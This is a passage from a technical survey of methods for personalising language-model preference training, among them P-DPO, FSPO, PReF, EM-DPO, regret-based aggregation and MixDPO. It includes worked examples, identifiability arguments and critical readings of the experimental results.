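### A loss with a personal and a generic term

Write the implicit reward for user $u$ as

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y,u)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The reference model does not receive the user embedding, and the normalising term cancels as before. The P-DPO loss is

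$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w,u)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l,u)\big)+(1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w,u_0)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l,u_0)\big)\Big]$$

Here $u_0$ stands for an unknown user. Each comparison counts twice, once with the embedding of the person who made it and once with the generic embedding $e_0$. Training updates the embeddings and the language model together.

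In the earlier example, 70% of annotators choose the recipe with probability 0.9 and the rest choose it with probability 0.1. The personal term is smallest when the implicit reward gap is 2.20 for the first group and −2.20 for the second. The generic term is smallest at 0.66, which is also the pooled DPO solution. A flexible enough network can reach all three values because it receives a different embedding in each case. The value of $\alpha$ matters in practice because the three cases share parameters. Li and colleagues set it to 0.5.

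A new user gets the generic embedding, plus the vectors for any text they supply. If they supply no text, they get roughly what pooled DPO would give them.

### Experiments with simulated users

The first experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. Li and colleagues took the ten annotators with the most comparisons and replaced their labels so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. They then trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, without giving it this rule.

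P-DPO wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three. The training data contained no empty summaries, so the model had extrapolated. Empty summaries were the right answer under the simulated preference, because if someone always prefers the shorter of two texts, the Bradley–Terry reward gap between them is infinite and the best text has no words. But an empty summary would be useless to a real person who likes brevity. The experiment shows that P-DPO can separate opposite preferences without a description of them, but it can also extrapolate a preference far beyond anything users have endorsed.

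The next table shows how often each model's implicit reward ranked held-out pairs correctly.

| Model | Prefer long | Prefer short | New annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 75% | 25% | 55% |
| P-DPO, individual offsets | 89% | 94% | 55% |
| P-DPO, five shared components | 89% | 95% | 55% |
| P-DPO, two shared components | 82% | 51% | 55% |

Pooled DPO was a weak baseline. A rule that always picked the longer summary would have scored 100%, 0% and 64% in the three columns, so pooled DPO had not fully learned even the majority's preference. The last row is also odd, because two components should be enough to describe two types of user. Training probably caused the failure, rather than a limit on what the mixture can represent, and P-DPO with five components learned much faster.

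Removing the generic term by setting $\alpha$ to 1 made little difference for known users, whose overall accuracy rose from 91% to 94%. However, accuracy for new annotators then fluctuated wildly during training.

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues treated the six opposed preferences from the Personalized Soups dataset as six users. They fine-tuned Tulu-7B on 8,000 to 9,000 comparisons per user, and GPT-4 judged its answers to 50 instructions. On average, P-DPO won 91% of comparisons with pooled DPO. It also won 70% against the model before fine-tuning with the user's preference written in the prompt, although P-DPO was never given that text.

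Both figures overstate the method's advantage. The users came in pairs with opposite preferences, so their labels largely cancelled when pooled, and P-DPO beat pooled DPO only slightly more often than it beat the untrained model with no preference in its prompt (89%). The prompted model had no preference training, so the 70% combines the benefit of training with the benefit of a learned embedding. GPT-4 had also produced the training labels. For the user who wanted very informative answers, P-DPO won only 48% of comparisons against the prompted model.

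### Real preferences in PRISM

PRISM contains real people's choices, collected in 2023 (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted an AI system to behave. They then wrote their own prompts, some on any subject they liked and others about their values or a controversial issue.

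Up to four language models from a pool of 21 answered the opening prompt of each conversation. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the model they rated highest, which gave two answers to choose from at every later turn. The models were instructed to stay under 50 words so that length would not dominate the ratings. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, or about five conversations and 46 ratings per person. Its participants are diverse but skew towards White, Western and English-speaking people.

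Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on PRISM with P-DPO and with pooled DPO, giving both models the participants' survey answers as text. GPT-4o played the part of each participant and compared the models' answers. P-DPO beat pooled DPO on 62% to 66% of 76 samples, depending on the design of the user model. Against the answers that participants had originally chosen, P-DPO won 61% to 62% of the time and pooled DPO won 42%.

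With only 76 samples, the standard error is almost 6 percentage points. A tie counted as a win for both sides, so two equally good models could each score above 50%. Half of the 20 participants were new to the model, which had no learned embedding for them. The win rates combine both halves. A version of P-DPO without the survey text won only 51% of the same samples, but 65% of a larger set of 256 samples from 70 people. The judge was a language model predicting each person's preferences, and P-DPO's lead over pooled DPO was much smaller when Kirk and colleagues later asked the participants themselves.

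### Learning from a handful of choices

In the experiment on summary length, the ten annotators each made about 2,300 comparisons. Li and colleagues repeated it with 40 annotators, and accuracy stayed above 90% even though the 30 new annotators averaged fewer than 500 comparisons each. But length is an unusually easy preference to learn, and hardly anyone using a chatbot will label even 500 pairs.

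Few-shot preference optimisation puts a user's past choices directly into the prompt. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, train a model to make use of them. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a user at random.
2. Put a few of that user's labelled comparisons into the prompt.
3. Add a question from a different comparison by the same user.
4. Compute a preference loss on the two answers to that question.

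By training on many users, the model learns to infer a person's tastes from examples. It can then serve a new user without further training, once they have chosen the answer they prefer in a few pairs. Eight such choices can distinguish at most 2⁸ = 256 kinds of user, so the model has to infer the user's other preferences from patterns it learned from other people.

Singh and colleagues mainly use a variant of DPO called IPO. Its loss is smallest when the difference between the two log-ratios is $1/(2\beta)$, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the difference grows. This should make IPO less prone to the runaway preference that produced empty summaries, although Singh and colleagues did not test this.

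Language models generated the training data, which contained over a million preferences, including those of 1,500 imaginary people for a task that involved answering everyday questions. Early descriptions of these people had so little detail that the simulated choices were nearly random, so the researchers had GPT-4o add details until the choices became consistent. The table shows how often each method beat the untrained model, Llama 3.2 3B, on questions and users held out from training. A language model given the user's full description judged the responses.

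| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Past choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| Pooled preference training (IPO) | 72.4% |
| FSPO with the DPO loss | 81.3% |
| FSPO with the IPO loss | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
| True description of the user in the prompt | 90.9% |

Showing past choices to an untrained model helped less than ordinary pooled training, so the model has to learn to use such examples. Writing a description also helped considerably, perhaps because language models have had much more training in following descriptions than in interpreting lists of choices.

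Singh and colleagues tested FSPO on 50 people, who labelled some pairs of answers and then judged answers to 11 new questions. The participants preferred FSPO to the untrained model 68% of the time and to a model trained to imitate varied answers 72% of the time. But in simulation, pooled training alone had beaten the untrained model 72% of the time, so a large part of the preference for FSPO might have nothing to do with the individual user.

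*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of choices in another way. Its method, PReF, first learns a few base reward functions from many users, then describes each new user's reward as a weighted sum of them. As in *Spectral Souping*, only the weights are specific to the new user. PReF adjusts the language model's output at generation time instead of training the model with DPO.

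After each reply, PReF chooses the next question by finding the pair of answers for which the remaining plausible coefficients give the most different predictions. With 15 questions chosen this way, it performed as well as with more than 40 random ones. In a test with 28 volunteers, PReF learned from 15 choices and then won 67% of comparisons with GPT-4o's default answers (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

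Neither human study showed participants answers tailored to someone else. That comparison would have separated the effect of knowing the user from the effect of changes that most people like.

A system can also ask about preferences directly. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) learn from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. For instance, people who want detailed explanations often like worked examples too, so one answer can reveal both preferences. Their system matched 80.8% of users' true preferences, compared with 68.5% for a questioner trained by reinforcement learning, and needed less than half as many interactions.

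### Choosing pairs when nobody has compared anything

Many users have never compared two answers but have left plenty of their own writing, such as reviews or emails. A developer can have a model generate several candidate texts and use the user's own writing to decide which are better. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (October 2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues ask which pair of candidates DPO should train on.

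Let $q(y)$ be the utility of a candidate to the user, and $g^+$ and $g^-$ the gradients of the log-probabilities of the better and worse candidates. Judging from this pair alone, expected utility rises fastest in the direction $q(y^+)\,g^+ + q(y^-)\,g^-$. A DPO step moves the parameters along $\beta\,\sigma(-\hat z)\,(g^+-g^-)$, where $\hat z$ is the implicit reward gap. The inner product of these two vectors estimates how much the step improves utility. If the two gradients are at right angles and both have squared length $C$, it simplifies to

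$$C\,\beta\,\sigma(-\hat z)\,\big(q(y^+)-q(y^-)\big)$$

Jin and colleagues therefore select the pair with the largest value of $\sigma(-\hat z)\,(q(y^+)-q(y^-))$. The first factor, which already scales each DPO step, favours pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Suppose one pair has a utility gap of 0.3 and the model ranks it correctly with $\hat z = 2$, giving a score of 0.036. A pair with a gap of 0.1 that the model ranks wrongly, with $\hat z = -1$, scores 0.073 and is the better choice.

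The experiments used LLaMA-2-7B on four writing tasks, with the 50 users with the longest histories. The prompt included similar texts the user had written before. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words the output shares with the user's real text.

| Training | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of users' texts | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
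| DPO, user's text against a random output | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by implicit reward (DICE) | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 | 0.339 |
| DPO, largest utility gap | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.383 |
| DPO, full selection rule | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

The choice of pairs matters. Pairing the user's own text against a random output, the most obvious method, did worse than plain imitation on three of the four tasks. Most of the improvement came from the utility gap alone, and the factor $\sigma(-\hat z)$ added little except on headlines.

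Jin and colleagues also used ROUGE as the utility $q$, so their method selected training pairs using the same measure that later scored it. DICE did not have this advantage. Word overlap with a user's text is only a rough measure of shared style, and no people judged the outputs. The results also provide little evidence about new users, who have no long history to draw on.

### Stating preferences in the prompt

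The simplest alternative to these methods is to write the user's preferences into the prompt. This needs no training, works immediately for new users, and lets people read and correct their own descriptions. Its success depends on how good the description is. In the FSPO experiments, prompting with a simulated user's true description worked as well as the best learned method, but real people write less complete descriptions. When Shenfeld and colleagues used instructions that PRISM participants had written for themselves, the answers beat unpersonalised ones 62% of the time. PReF reached 77% after five choices and 80% after ten. The judge was again a language model, and most of the preference data were simulated because no two PRISM participants had rated the same answers.

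In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) found that giving a model more description of the user does not always improve its advice on personal dilemmas. They used profiles of 152 Americans who had completed a 57-item questionnaire about 19 values, such as security, achievement and tolerance. A language model rated how strongly each answer expressed the values relevant to the dilemma, and they measured how well the resulting ranking of values matched the user's own. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

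| Information or training | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.133 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.292 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 |
| DPO adapters for selected values | 0.377 |
| Adapters and selected values in the prompt | 0.522 |

The selective prompt names the two values that matter most to the user among those the dilemma raises, along with relevant values that the user cares little about. This worked better than listing all 19 values. DPO alone did about as well as the selective prompt, and combining them did much better than either alone.

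Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each value rather than for each person, so a new user has to fill in the questionnaire but needs no training run. Human readers rated the logic of the answers lower with the combined method, at 3.88 out of 5, than with the unmodified model, at 4.10. Readers also noticed less of a difference than we would expect from the correlations. The selective prompt raised their ratings of the chosen values only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale.

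### Guessing tastes from demographic attributes

In the table above, age, gender and nationality were almost useless as a substitute for a new user's choices, although they are easy to collect. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested them more widely by asking five open models how a person with given attributes would rate a text. It tried every combination of attributes on five tasks and compared the models' predictions with ratings by people who had those attributes.

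The best results usually came from one to three attributes. For toxicity, adding sexual orientation or gender identity and political affiliation raised Mistral's agreement with people from 0.276 to 0.323, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The full set of eight attributes was never the best, which is partly to be expected because it is only one of 255 combinations. Choosing the best combination after seeing the results also exaggerates the benefit of the small sets. But some attributes clearly reduced agreement on their own. For politeness, four of the five models did best with no attributes, and adding race cut Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

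Grouping users by demographics still pools people with different preferences. If 70% of a group like short answers, a model that gives the whole group short answers fits the group better on average but still fails the other 30%. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports a similar pattern for cultural values. Demographic profiles brought five of seven models closer to the average of the user's group, mostly by drawing on stereotypes. Inferring the user's values from dialogue better preserved individual differences.

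People also seem to care how a system learns about them. Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM participants to rate methods of personalisation from 0 to 100 for usefulness, comfort and control. Methods that rely on stated preferences or explicit ratings averaged 74.2, while those that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 52.5.

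## What if nobody knows which users belong together?

Demographic labels are a poor guide to a person's tastes, and few people make enough comparisons for a model to learn their tastes from scratch. A model could learn more from each comparison if we knew which users were alike, and their choices give some evidence of this. P-DPO uses that evidence indirectly when it describes each user as a mixture of shared components. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) introduces expectation-maximisation DPO (EM-DPO), which uses the evidence directly to sort annotators into user types and trains one language model for each type.

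### Guessing types and retraining

If we knew each annotator's type, we could easily train a model for each type. If we had a model for each type, we could easily guess each annotator's type. EM-DPO starts with neither, so it alternates between the two problems. The developer chooses the number of types, $K$, and each round has two steps:

1. For every annotator, calculate how well each type's current model predicts that person's choices, and convert the results into probabilities of belonging to each type.
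2. Retrain each type's model with DPO on everyone's comparisons, counting each comparison in proportion to the probability that its annotator belongs to that type.

Let $\rho_k$ be the estimated share of annotators who belong to type $k$, and let $p_k(c_{ij})$ be the probability that model $k$'s implicit reward gives to the $j$-th choice of annotator $i$. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the annotator belongs to type $k$:

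$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\rho_k\prod_j p_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell}\rho_\ell\prod_j p_\ell(c_{ij})}$$

The new $\rho_k$ is the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over all annotators.

Suppose one model currently favours short answers, the other favours careful ones, and the two have equal shares. Ana has made three choices and Ben two. The table shows the probability of those choices under each model.

| Choice | Short-answer model | Careful-answer model |
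|---|---|---|
| Ana's first | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Ana's second | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Ana's third | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ben's first | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Ben's second | 0.4 | 0.8 |

For Ana, the products are 0.224 and 0.072, so she belongs to the short-answer type with probability 0.224/0.296 = 0.76. For Ben, the products are 0.12 and 0.56, so his probability is 0.18. The short-answer model now trains on Ana's comparisons weighted by 0.76 and Ben's by 0.18, while the careful-answer model trains on the same comparisons weighted by 0.24 and 0.82. The estimated share of the short-answer type falls from 0.5 to 0.47.

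Ana's third choice fits the careful-answer model better, but it still counts mainly towards the short-answer model because EM-DPO assigns whole people to types, rather than individual choices. If retraining changes the probabilities of her three choices to 0.85, 0.80 and 0.45 under the short-answer model and 0.25, 0.30 and 0.65 under the careful-answer model, her probability of belonging to the short-answer type rises to 0.85 in the next round.

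The method therefore needs to know which comparisons came from the same annotator, but not what type of person that annotator is. It also assumes that people of different types see the same mix of prompts. PRISM probably violates this assumption, because its participants wrote their own prompts, and what someone asks about may be evidence of their type.

The $K$ models also need to start out different. If they began as identical copies, they would all predict each choice equally well, so they would receive the same training and never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by first clustering annotators according to the texts they preferred. They warn that the algorithm is sensitive to this initial clustering and can settle on a poor solution.

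### Opposite tastes can look like indifference

Even with unlimited data, some populations are impossible to sort into types if each person makes only one comparison. To prove this, Chidambaram and colleagues assume that a person's reward for an answer is $b\cdot\psi$, where $\psi$ lists the answer's features, such as length and formality, and $b$ describes how much the person likes each feature. Suppose half of users have tastes $b$ and the other half have exactly opposite tastes, $-b$. If $d$ is the difference in features between two answers, the first answer's share of the votes is

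$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(b\cdot d)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-b\cdot d)=\tfrac12$$

because $\sigma(-u)=1-\sigma(u)$. Every pair of answers splits the vote evenly, whatever $b$ is. A population of completely indifferent people would produce the same votes, so adding more users or more prompts cannot tell the two populations apart.

This problem also arises when the groups are unequal. If 60% of users have tastes $b$ and 40% have tastes $-b$, the votes are the same as if 20% had tastes $b$ and everyone else were indifferent. In general, vote shares depend only on how many more people hold each taste than hold its opposite. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (2009), an econometrics paper, reaches the same conclusion for a related model of choice.

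Pairs can be enough if nobody's tastes are the opposite of anyone else's. This is true whenever everybody's tastes lie on the same side of some dividing plane, a condition that *Nonparametric classes for identification in random coefficients models* (2021) describes. The condition would hold, for example, if everyone valued accuracy at least a little. The assumption is reasonable for questions of quality, but less so for political questions or matters of style.

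### What a third answer reveals

Asking each person to choose the best of three answers solves the problem. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer have length scores of −1, 0 and 1. Half of users like length, with $b = 2$, and half dislike it, with $b = -2$. If users compare two answers at a time, every pair splits evenly, as it would if all users were indifferent to length. When users choose among all three, 44% choose the short answer, 44% the long one and only 12% the medium one, whereas indifferent users would choose each a third of the time.

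The medium answer does badly because both groups have something they like better. A person with taste $b$ chooses it with probability $1/(1+e^{b}+e^{-b})$, which is the same for $b$ and $-b$ and falls as the taste grows stronger in either direction. We can use the votes on pairs to tell which direction is more popular and the votes on the medium answer to tell how strong people's tastes are.

If the answers vary enough, the whole distribution of tastes can be determined by having each user choose once among three answers. Chidambaram and colleagues take this result from *The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012). It requires rewards to be linear in known features, which must be able to vary slightly in every direction around zero. Users' tastes must also be independent of the answers they see. Finally, extreme tastes must be rare enough for the distribution's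 averages, variances and higher moments to determine it. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy this condition.

The theorem assumes infinitely many users, so it doesn't establish how many a developer needs. A language model learns its own features during training, so the linear result is only a guide to what EM-DPO can recover.

Many varied comparisons from the same person also work. Suppose someone chooses the longer of two otherwise similar answers 73% of the time, and the answers differ by one unit of length. The log-odds then give a taste for length of 1. If the same person chooses an answer that is one unit longer and one unit more formal only 27% of the time, the two tastes must add up to −1, so the taste for formality is −2. This calculation needs at least as many independent pairs as there are features, and enough choices to estimate each probability. If the features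 were the 4,096 numbers that Llama-3-8B uses to represent a token, it would need thousands of pairs per person.

Recovering the types in a population takes much less data than recovering each person's exact tastes. Chidambaram and colleagues state that pairwise comparisons are insufficient for any finite number per user, but their proof covers only one comparison per user, and its counterexample fails with two. If people with $b\cdot d = 2$ and $b\cdot d=-2$ each judge the same pair twice, 79% give the same answer both times, compared with 50% of indifferent people. This fits the result, cited by Halpern and colleagues, that two comparisons per annotator can be enough when rewards have a suitable linear structure.

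Choices among three answers are therefore most valuable when each user gives very little feedback or when the data do not show which choices came from the same user. PRISM's ratings of opening answers already contain such choices, although most DPO training would turn them into pairs.

### Tests on simulated annotators

Chidambaram and colleagues first tested EM-DPO on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international polls. They simulated 1,500 annotators from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each answering 32 questions. The preferred answer followed the poll results for the annotator's country, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. They then trained Mistral 7B without any data on the annotators' countries.

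Compared with pooled DPO, EM-DPO raised accuracy on British preferences from 68.1% to 71.0% and on Pakistani preferences from 75.4% to 76.7%, but did slightly worse for Indonesia and Mexico. Averaged over the four countries, accuracy was 73.5% for EM-DPO, 73.0% for pooled DPO and 74.0% for models trained with the true country labels. If each country's figure comes from the 256 evaluation examples listed in the paper's settings, its standard error is almost 3 percentage points, so the experiment shows no clear gain in accuracy.

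EM-DPO produced a larger gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected answers than even the models that had the true labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO found structure within the countries. But each simulated annotator drew every answer from the country's poll results, so no country contained consistent subgroups. Training can also widen the gap by moving the model further from the reference model.

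The second experiment tested opposite tastes. It used 990 short phrases that describe personality, such as "act wild and crazy", each scored on one of five traits. Of the simulated users, 30% had one personality, 30% had its exact opposite, and 40% had a third. Each user made a single choice from either two or three phrases. The table shows how often the models ranked pairs correctly.

| Training | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
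|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Clustering by text, three options | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| Clustering by text, two options | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| Pooled DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

The results for pairs match the theory's predictions. The opposite personalities cancel out, so the votes reflect only the third, which pooled DPO learns better than EM-DPO does. Adding a third option to each comparison raises EM-DPO's accuracy for the first personality from 51.5% to 58.4%. But this is far below the 76.0% achieved with true labels, so EM-DPO can fail to find the types in practice even when they are identifiable in principle.

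The comparison also favours three options because each user supplies more information. Choosing the best of three phrases shows that it beats two others, not just one. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of comparisons.

Both experiments favour EM-DPO in how a model is chosen for each group. The researchers score every model on the group's held-out preferences and report the best one. In use, a new person would first have to make some choices so that the system could guess their type. The researchers also set the number of types to four using validation data from each true group, which a developer who did not know the groups would not have.

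### One model for several types

Sometimes a service has to give everyone the same model, or knows nothing about a new user. Chidambaram and colleagues propose combining the types' models into a single policy that keeps the largest regret as small as possible. A type's regret is the average reward it loses because it does not get its own model:

$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^*}[r_k]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k]$$

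Here $\pi_k^*$ is the model trained for type $k$ and $\pi$ is the shared policy. The method, min-max regret aggregation, starts by weighting every type equally and trains the shared policy with DPO for a few batches. It then measures each type's regret, gives more weight to types with high regret, and repeats. A version that needs less computation does no further training. It picks one of the existing models at random for each answer, using the probabilities that minimise the largest regret.

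The next table shows each inferred type's regret when the shared policy came from further training, with negative values set to zero. Regret can be negative because a type's own model also has to stay close to the reference model, so another policy may earn more reward by moving further from it.

| Shared policy | Global opinions | Personality |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret | 0, 0, **1.73**, 0 | 0, **3.44**, 0, 1.74 |
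| Pooled DPO | 0.78, 0, **3.18**, 0 | 0, **4.14**, 0, 1.46 |
| Types' models, equally mixed | 2.84, 2.61, **3.54**, 0 | 5.98, **6.26**, 4.44, 4.80 |

On the global opinions data, the largest regret fell from 3.18 with pooled DPO to 1.73 with the shared policy. If every answer fell short by these amounts, the worst-off type would prefer its own model's answer to pooled DPO's 96% of the time and to the shared policy's 85% of the time. On the personality data, the largest regret fell less, from 4.14 to 3.44.

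The paper's discussion matches the four types in the global opinions data to the four countries, but EM-DPO inferred those types, and the paper calculates their regret from the implicit rewards of EM-DPO's own models. If EM-DPO sorted people badly, the shared policy would be fair to the inferred types rather than to real groups. No test measured regret for the actual countries or personalities.

### Why regret works where the lowest reward does not

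Maximising the reward of the worst-off type might look simpler, but Shirali and colleagues rule it out because comparisons leave an unknown constant in each type's rewards. Regret might seem to have the same flaw, since it also compares types. But it subtracts one reward from another for the same type, so the constant cancels:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^*}[r_k]+c_k\big)-\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k]+c_k\big)=R_k(\pi)$$

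The table shows the rewards of three answers for two types of user. The last two columns give each answer's lowest reward and largest regret.

| Answer | Type A | Type B | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Long | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Both rules choose the medium answer. Adding 10 to all of type B's rewards would not change B's choices or either type's regrets. But type A would then have the lower reward for every answer, so maximising the lowest reward would select the short answer.

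The proof by Shirali and colleagues in favour of weighted sums does not apply to regret, because regret depends on the best answer available to each type as well as on the answers being ranked. Suppose a fourth answer gives A a reward of −10 and B a reward of 9. B's regret for each of the original answers rises by 5, and the long answer now has the smallest maximum regret, although neither type's reward for it has changed. Average reward does not have this problem, because adding an answer leaves the averages of the others unchanged.

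Regret, like average reward, gives more influence to people who choose more consistently, but it does not weight groups by size as average reward does. This protects a minority of 5%, but also gives a spurious type containing a few erratic annotators as much influence as the majority.

### When the groups are known

If a dataset records each annotator's group, there is no need to infer types. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, put the group in the prompt and minimise the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

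$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal{D}_g)$$

During training, groups that have accumulated more loss count for more, and an adjustment for group size keeps small groups from falling behind. (The paper abbreviates the method to GRPO, which now usually refers to an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.)

The model sees the group in the prompt, so emphasising the worst-off group matters only when the groups must share limited parameters or training time, as with MAESTRO's adversary. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method helps little when the groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

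They tested a version with the IPO loss on Gemma-2B, using GlobalOpinionQA responses from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary IPO, it improved the loss and accuracy of the worst-performing country and narrowed the gap between countries. But the preferred answer in each training pair was the country's most popular option, so the model learned nothing about people who disagreed with the most common view in their country.

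The method also has the same problem as MAESTRO, in that a poor score may already be the best possible. No model can reduce the DPO loss below 0.69 for a group that splits evenly on every pair, whereas the loss can fall to 0.20 for a group that agrees 95% of the time. Minimising the worst loss could therefore concentrate training on a divided group even when its loss cannot fall any further. Minimising the worst regret instead would avoid this.

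### Guessing the type of each comparison

Other methods ignore which choices came from the same person. In *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025) train several policies, called experts, and estimate how likely each expert is to explain each comparison. In the earlier example, with equal shares, this would assign Ana's three choices to the short-answer expert with probabilities of 0.73, 0.64 and 0.40, instead of 0.76 for all three. In Mix-DPO, the experts' shares are the same for every prompt. In MoE-DPO, a small network sets them according to the prompt and can also use information about the user.

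Mix-DPO cannot distinguish users with opposite tastes from indifferent users unless the data shows which choices came from the same user. MoE-DPO can separate them only if the prompt or user information gives some evidence of the user's type. MoE-DPO is therefore better suited to differences between tasks than to differences between people who ask the same question.

Bohne and colleagues tested Mix-DPO by training GPT-2 to write film reviews, with preferences based on sentiment, informativeness and grammar. Three experts sharing most of their parameters scored higher than ordinary DPO for sentiment (0.654 against 0.610) and grammar (0.241 against 0.216), but lower for informativeness (0.326 against 0.363). The experts' average probabilities for the matching kinds of preference were 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, close to the 0.33 expected with no specialisation, although the paper reports a clear separation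 between them.

The MoE-DPO test used prompts from film and book reviews, and the network that chose between experts learned to distinguish the two kinds. Sentiment scores rose from 0.603 to 0.639 for films and from 0.648 to 0.734 for books. The preferred reviews were positive in both cases, so these results are evidence that experts can specialise by subject, but they don't show whether experts can represent conflicting preferences.

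### Differences in strength

MixDPO is a separate method despite its similar name. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, keep a single policy but let the strength of preferences vary. They replace DPO's fixed $\beta$ with a random one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p(\beta)}\,\sigma(\beta\,h_\theta)\Big]$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. MixDPO learns the distribution $p(\beta)$, which is either log-normal or gamma, along with the policy. Both distributions allow only positive values, so MixDPO assumes that everyone is more likely to choose the same answer and that people differ only in how consistently they do so. If 60% of people firmly prefer one answer and 40% firmly prefer the other, MixDPO fits a weak preference that everyone shares.

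Imai and colleagues compared the trained models with models that had only supervised fine-tuning, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The table gives win rates for Pythia-2.8B on PRISM, on the cross-cultural dataset Community Alignment, and on Anthropic HH, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Method | PRISM | Community Alignment | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.1% | 35.9% | 69.3% |
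| MixDPO, log-normal | 59.6% | 41.2% | 71.7% |
| MixDPO, gamma | 62.3% | 47.6% | 58.2% |

On PRISM, MixDPO also increased the average log-probability gap between preferred and rejected answers for the demographic groups studied. The gains in win rate on PRISM were smaller with Llama-3.2-1B, at about 3 percentage points. The gamma version did much worse than DPO on Anthropic HH with both models. Imai and colleagues say that MixDPO behaves like ordinary DPO when preferences are uniform. The learned variance was low on Anthropic HH, so by their account the gamma version should have performed about as well as DPO.

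The win rates measure the general quality of answers, as judged by one language model, so they do not show whether people with different views were better served. Imai and colleagues state that they model how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

### What does a disagreement mean?

An algorithm can also treat annotators who disagree with the majority as unreliable. *RE-PO* (2025) uses updates similar to EM-DPO's to estimate each annotator's reliability, then gives less weight to labels from those who score low. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, it raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1%. The improvement suggests that some of the labels it discounted were noise. But a method that assumes one correct answer would also give low scores to a minority with consistent preferences of their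 own, and a general test of quality would not show how much worse the model had become for them.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what data could show why users disagree. They distinguish three explanations: people differ in lasting ways, their choices vary at random, or they have no preference but the form requires a choice. All three can produce an even split, as the table shows.

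| Population | Votes | Same person changes answer | Chooses "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the answers | 50/50 | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm, opposite camps | 50/50 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50/50 | 50% | 100% |

To measure lasting differences, they score one answer as +1, the other as −1 and no preference as 0. Each person has an average score on a question, and $\tau$ is the variance of these averages across people. If $D_{\text{different}}$ is the chance that two people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one person gives different answers on two occasions, then

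$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}})$$

For example, on a question with a 60/40 vote, two people drawn at random disagree 48% of the time. If a person asked twice changes their answer 18% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.6. The 60/40 vote alone is compatible with any $\tau$ from 0 to 0.96. Repeating questions measures $\tau$, but distinguishing wavering from having no preference requires letting people decline to choose.

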